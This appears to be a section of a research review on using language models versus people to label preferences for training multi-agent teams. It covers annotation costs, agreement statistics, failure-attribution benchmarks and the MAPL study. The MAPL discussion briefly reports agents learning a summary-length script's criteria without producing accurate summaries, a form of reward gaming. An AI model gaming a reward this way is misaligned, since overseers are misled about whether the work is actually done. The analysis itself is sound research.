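The usual argument for synthetic labels is that they save time and money. *VLP* (2025) describes human labels as time-consuming and expensive, and GPT-4o labelled a SMAC pair for about a tenth of a cent. However, people can label short clips quickly. Kim, Park and colleagues needed one to two hours for 1,000 AntMaze pairs, or 4 to 7 seconds each. At that pace, the 38,000 SMAC pairs would take 38 to 76 hours, compared with more than 600 hours at a minute each. A battle between two teams takes longer to judge than a three-second clip of one robot, so the actual time is probably between these estimates.

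A model can also keep labelling new trajectories throughout training, when no person would be available, which helps when policies change quickly. But extra labels average out only random mistakes, and the human labels in *Preference Transformer* were useful even in batches of 100 to 1,000.

Unlike a crowd, a script never contradicts itself, but it can be consistently wrong, as with the flipped robot. When people give contradictory labels to a close pair, the contradictions help show how close the pair is.

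One argument for human labels is that models share errors. If one model labels everything, its blind spots affect the whole dataset. Adding more models helps little, since nine of them were equivalent to about two independent votes. People share errors too, especially if they all learn from the same five examples. Workers from different backgrounds probably have fewer blind spots in common than models trained on similar text, but none of these studies measured this.

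Synthetic labellers also miss context. EPDMS penalises a car for leaving its lane even if it is going around an obstacle, and GPT-4o received only 16 numbers for each SMAC battle. DriveJudge shows that giving the labeller more context can work, but it was trained on people's verdicts, so it still needs human labels at an earlier stage.

The lack of an independent check is the most serious objection, because it hides the other two. If one source provides both the labels and the evaluation, the evaluation never reveals that source's mistakes. In SMAC, the win rate is an independent check. Tasks without a reward have no comparable check, and those are the tasks for which people need preference labels.

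A small human audit would fill this gap. If a person labels 100 randomly chosen pairs and agrees with the model on 80, the true agreement rate is probably within 8 points of 80%. With 400 pairs, which take less than seven hours at a minute each, the margin is about 4 points. A second person should label the same pairs, since a model can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

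### Combining a few human labels with many synthetic ones

*Preference VLM* (2025) describes a method in which a vision-language model labels randomly chosen pairs and a filter sorts the labels into clean and noisy. People then relabel some of the noisy pairs, up to a fixed limit. The reward model trains on both model and human labels, and the human labels are also used to fine-tune the vision-language model.

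For example, suppose a model labels 2,000 pairs with 70% accuracy. The filter marks 800 labels as noisy, of which 400 are right, and 1,200 as clean, of which 1,000 are right. People relabel 300 of the noisy pairs with 95% accuracy, and the researcher discards the other 500. The remaining 1,500 labels are about 86% correct. If people instead relabelled 300 random pairs and the researcher kept all 2,000, the labels would be about 74% correct.

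The weakness is that the supposedly clean pairs in this example still include 200 wrong labels, which are likely to be the confident, repeated mistakes that RIME's filter also tends to miss. Using 50 human labels to check a random sample of the supposedly clean pairs would reveal about 8 of these errors, enough to show that the set still contains wrong labels.

In DriveCritic, a person labelled the whole test set, while the training labels came from GPT-5 and a fixed rule. GPT-5 labelled the progress pairs. For the pairs that trade lane keeping against progress, Song and colleagues marked the human driver's path as better, because the annotator had chosen it in 92% of such test pairs. The training labels are imperfect, but their mistakes can't inflate the test score if the test labels are independent. That independence is in some doubt, because Sun and colleagues describe the same test set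 as labelled by GPT-4 and verified by people.

DriveJudge combines people, rules and a model in one score. The model decides which of seven driving rules apply to a scene, and ordinary code computes the score for each rule:

score = Σ g × w × s / Σ g × w

Here s is a rule's score from 0 to 1, w is its weight, and g is the model's judgement of whether the rule applies. Suppose a car leaves its lane to pass a parked van. It scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 on the other six rules, so with equal weights its overall score is 6/7, or 0.86. If the model sets g to 0 for lane keeping, the overall score rises to 1. A collision would still lower it, provided the model doesn't also set g to 0 for the collision rule.

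Sun and colleagues trained g on human verdicts, marking a rule as irrelevant to a scene if it gave a low score to a clip that people judged reasonable. After a second training stage on pairs with preference labels, DriveJudge matched the reference labels on 862 pairs from DriveCritic's test set at a rate 6.5 points higher than Song and colleagues' model.

The same division of labour could work for SMAC. A script would count the surviving units exactly, and a language model would determine whether survival matters for each type of unit. The model could drop the survival rule for Banelings, which self-destruct. A few hundred human judgments of battles might be enough to test whether it drops the rule for the right units.

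## Human-annotated records of language-model teams

Experts have annotated several hundred records of language-model teams, describing what went wrong in each. These annotations allow a direct comparison between a language model's reading of a team's work and a person's, but they don't show which of two records is better.

### Trajectories made of text

A language-model team usually consists of several copies of a model with different instructions. One might plan, another search the web and a third check the answer. An action is a message or a tool call, such as a web search or a command that runs a program. The trajectory is a log of these actions, and the state is the conversation so far plus whatever the tools have changed.

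An LLM annotator can read this log directly, so nobody has to reduce it to 16 numbers first. The log also shows what each agent did, which O-MAPL's battle summaries left out, so the annotator can see if an agent contributed nothing.

These records can be too long to judge reliably. Suppose a team takes 40 steps and each step adds 500 tokens. The messages alone come to 20,000 tokens. Each agent also receives an input, which may contain the whole conversation up to that point. If they all do, including every input would add 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 390,000 tokens. In *Plan-RewardBench*, several judges did worse than chance above 32,000 tokens.

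A log without the inputs is shorter but doesn't show why the agents acted as they did. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the full record of inputs, outputs, tool results and each agent's set-up. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs, 176 from two multi-agent systems and 44 from a single coding agent. For the coding agent, the annotators treated parts such as planning and tool use as separate components.

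### Tests as rules

A script can check the result of a run, though it can't judge the conversation. It can run a program's tests, compare an answer with the known one, or check whether a travel plan stays within budget. A rule can then prefer the run with the better result, but like ranking battles by victory or defeat, it gives no label when both runs succeed or both fail. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs, of which 58% failed. If two attempts at the same task each failed independently at that rate, both would fail in 34% of pairs and both would succeed in 18%, leaving about half of the pairs unlabeled. The real share is probably higher, since both attempts tend to fail on hard tasks and succeed on easy ones.

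A failed test also doesn't always mean that the agents failed. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of software tasks, separates agents' errors from defects in the task, such as ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments. Suppose the instructions ask a team to round a total but don't specify how, and the test accepts only a total that is rounded down. A team that rounds to the nearest whole number can fail, and the rule then marks it as worse than a team that happened to round down. Annotators in the study separated the two kinds of failure with an agreement score of 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study also introduces an LLM judge that can run code and tests to investigate a failure, instead of only reading the log.

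### Agreement on failure categories

The best-known classification of team failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of 2025. The work behind it involved six expert annotators and covered seven frameworks for building teams and more than 200 tasks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking the result. For example, agents may repeat steps, lose track of the conversation, or ignore what a teammate told them.

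The experts' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The experts developed the taxonomy through repeated rounds of checking their agreement, so 0.88 measures agreement among people who share carefully worked-out definitions. People who read the logs without that preparation would probably agree less.

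MAST also comes with an LLM annotator. OpenAI's o1, given a few worked examples, matched the experts on 94% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is the better guide because it corrects for chance agreement. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, since (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) is about 0.77. Chance agreement is that high when most answers are "no". If the model and the experts reported failures equally often, each failure mode was present in about 15% of cases on average, and a labeller that never reported a failure would have matched the experts about 85% of the time. The result is still good, since o1 came fairly close to the experts' agreement with each other.

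MAST's categories fit some teams better than others. The systems used to develop MAST share a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep private information, and finds that three MAST modes do not arise there: repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets. Other failures do, such as an agent never discovering what a teammate can do. An LLM annotator that works from MAST's list could miss these.

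Turning a list of failures into a preference also requires deciding how serious each failure is, which is the same problem as choosing the weights in a reward function. Suppose team A repeats two steps and ignores a teammate once but still finds the right answer, while team B makes a single mistake in its final check and gets the answer wrong. A script that counted failures would rank team B higher.

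### Naming the agent and the step

A per-agent label must identify who caused a failure, not just the failure's category. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from 127 language-model systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Together they spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

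Zhang and colleagues then had language models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, look for the decisive error in each log. The model either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it judged to be a decisive error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. Accuracy was lower on longer logs. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

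Later tests did somewhat better on the step. *DeFA* (2026) repeated the step-by-step method on all 184 logs with three models, and Chen and colleagues tested several methods on TraceElephant:

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, step by step, three models in 2026 | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
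| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records, correct answer withheld | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant, full records and re-running the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In all the TraceElephant rows, the model searches the record for the parts it needs. This did slightly better than reading the whole record in a single prompt (62.2% and 28.1%), which in turn did better than the two other ways of splitting up the record. In the last row, the model also restarted the team from a suspected step and checked what changed.

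Giving the model the inputs and a description of the system raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%. Chen and colleagues also estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone, so missing information explains part of the low scores there. Accuracy also varied by model, but not simply by age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024) were among the stronger models on TraceElephant, while two smaller open models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, did worse. Models released in 2026 may do better than any of these.

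Specialized training can also make up for a model's small size. *AgenTracer* presents an 8-billion-parameter model trained to attribute failures, partly on examples its developers created by inserting faults. On Who&When, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%.

In *DeFA*, the step-by-step method found the exact step in about a quarter of logs and came within three steps in about 60%. A three-step margin is easy to hit in a short log. In a ten-step log, for example, always answering "step 5" would fall within the margin whenever the correct step is between 2 and 8.

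### When experts disagree about blame

TraceElephant's annotators first worked independently, then settled uncertain cases together. Before the discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Because the experts often disagreed about the step, some of the models' step choices that were marked wrong may be defensible.

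Disagreement about blame can also come from how responsibility is defined. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 10, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 12. Under the definition in Who&When, the research agent is responsible, because correcting step 10 would have saved the run. Under the definition in TraceElephant, the fact-checking agent is responsible, because the team could still have recovered until that agent missed the error. Neither definition is wrong, but a researcher who turns blame into training labels would penalise a different agent depending on which one they use.

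### From blame to preference labels

These studies measure whether a language model can classify a failure or identify who caused it. A preference label requires judging which of two runs is better, so accuracy on one task doesn't carry over to the other. Naming the decisive step is harder in that a random guess in a 40-step log is right 2.5% of the time, while a random preference is right half the time. But it is also easier, because the model is told that the run failed. When it compares two runs without seeing their results, it has to work out whether either of them failed.

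Human-annotated collections are also small. *CatchBench* (2026) lists several others, including TRAIL (148 records with 841 marked errors), AgentRx (170 failed records) and AgentErrorBench (200). As described, they mark errors in individual records and don't provide preferences between pairs. At 27 minutes per log, reading both logs in 2,000 pairs to produce such preferences would take about 1,800 hours, although an annotator who only has to choose the better run may not need to find the exact step where an error occurred.

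Who&When and TraceElephant could be a good starting point for checking a language model's preference labels because they contain only failures. A test can't rank two failed runs, so a language model's judgment would be most useful for these pairs. Two of the systems in TraceElephant attempted tasks from the same two benchmarks, so some tasks may have two failed attempts. Experts could choose the attempt that came closer to succeeding, and researchers could compare those choices with a language model's.

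*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a larger source of pairs that needs no human reading. It contains 12,326 failed trajectories, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the errors that turned success into failure, which identifies the responsible agent, the decisive step and the type of error. Each failed run can therefore be paired with a successful run that is identical up to the error, and the better trajectory is known. Removing the final results from both would make the pair a test of whether an LLM annotator notices the error. The method resembles KC's damaged texts, but it also identifies the agent to blame. Injected errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones teams make on their own, so this test would complement one with human labels, not replace it.

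Using current attributions of failure directly as per-agent labels would be risky. When the correct answer was withheld, the best method that only read the records identified the right agent in 59% of TraceElephant's failures. Training on that method's labels would penalise the wrong agent in the other 41%.

### Training language-model teams on preferences

In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, trained teams of language models on preference labels. They call their method MAPL. In the main version, two agents work on the same task without seeing each other's output, and a script merges their answers. They tested four tasks:

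- In the summary task, one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other writes a detailed one.
- In the coding task, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function that should call it.
- In the tool task, the agents divide up the function calls that a request needs.
- In the travel task, one agent plans transport and accommodation and the other plans meals and sights.

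Liu and colleagues use preference labels because good rewards are hard to write, but every label in their experiments comes from a fixed reward function. They use the return rule from the StarCraft experiments and discard ties. The pseudocode describes a "human annotator following oracle reward", where an oracle is a source that is correct by definition, but no person or language model labelled anything.

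MAPL can learn from the labels with or without a separate reward model. These are average results over five training runs, in percent:

| Method | Summary score | Code passes tests | Correct tool calls | Travel plan makes sense | Plan also meets budget and wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two untrained agents | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 8.3 |
| One untrained model of similar total size | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 | 9.6 |
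| Two agents, labels and reward model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 | 13.1 |
| Two agents, labels without reward model | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| Two agents, trained on the reward itself (MAGRPO) | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 | 12.5 |

Training on labels with a reward model improved the two-agent team on every measure. Training without a reward model made the team worse on the travel task than it was before training. In the tool task, both teams trained on labels still did far worse than a single untrained model. Letting the agents share all their information greatly increased the proportion of correct calls in that task, to between 38.5% and 48.3%.

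Liu and colleagues stress that the team trained on labels sometimes beat the one trained on the reward itself. On the travel task, the margin of 13.1% to 12.5% is too small to mean much. They tested on 22 trips, so if each of the five runs planned every trip once, the difference is less than one plan out of 110. Another method that trained on the reward, and also estimated the value of the whole team's situation, reached 25.0%. Using labels also took more computation. On the tool task, training with a reward model took 30 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for MAGRPO.

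In the summary task, the script that computes the reward checks whether the second summary is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the first, whether it contains more than twice as many different words, how much vocabulary the summaries share, and whether they use transition words. It doesn't compare the summaries with the post, so two fluent summaries of a different post would earn the same score. A gain from 22.9 to 92.9 therefore shows that the agents learned the script's criteria, but it is little evidence that their summaries were accurate. A language model that read the post could easily reject summaries of the wrong one, so this task is an obvious one for testing an LLM annotator.

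The other scripts were written with some thought to teamwork. The tool task's reward subtracts points for an inactive agent, and the coding reward gives 1.5 of its 4 points when the main function actually uses the helper. Even so, one agent again did all the work in the coding task when Liu and colleagues used only pairs recorded before training, however many pairs they added. The untrained models almost never cooperated, so the recordings contained hardly any good examples to prefer. Collecting new pairs as the team improved fixed the problem.

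MAPL would also be harder to run with people than its description suggests. After labelling 20 pairs, it keeps the four whose winners have the highest reward. A person who only chooses between two trajectories doesn't provide that score, so preference labels alone can't replace the reward function. Liu and colleagues suggest using a learned reward model or another measure instead, but their main results depend on the true reward.

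Most encouragingly, few labels are needed. The comparison between recordings made before training and those collected during it needed only 80 labelled pairs per task, 16 of them for training. At one minute per pair, a person could label a task's 80 pairs in an hour and 20 minutes, and an LLM annotator could do it for a few cents or dollars. Relabelling the same pairs and rerunning MAPL would show how often the script, the person and the model disagree, and whether their disagreements change what the team learns.
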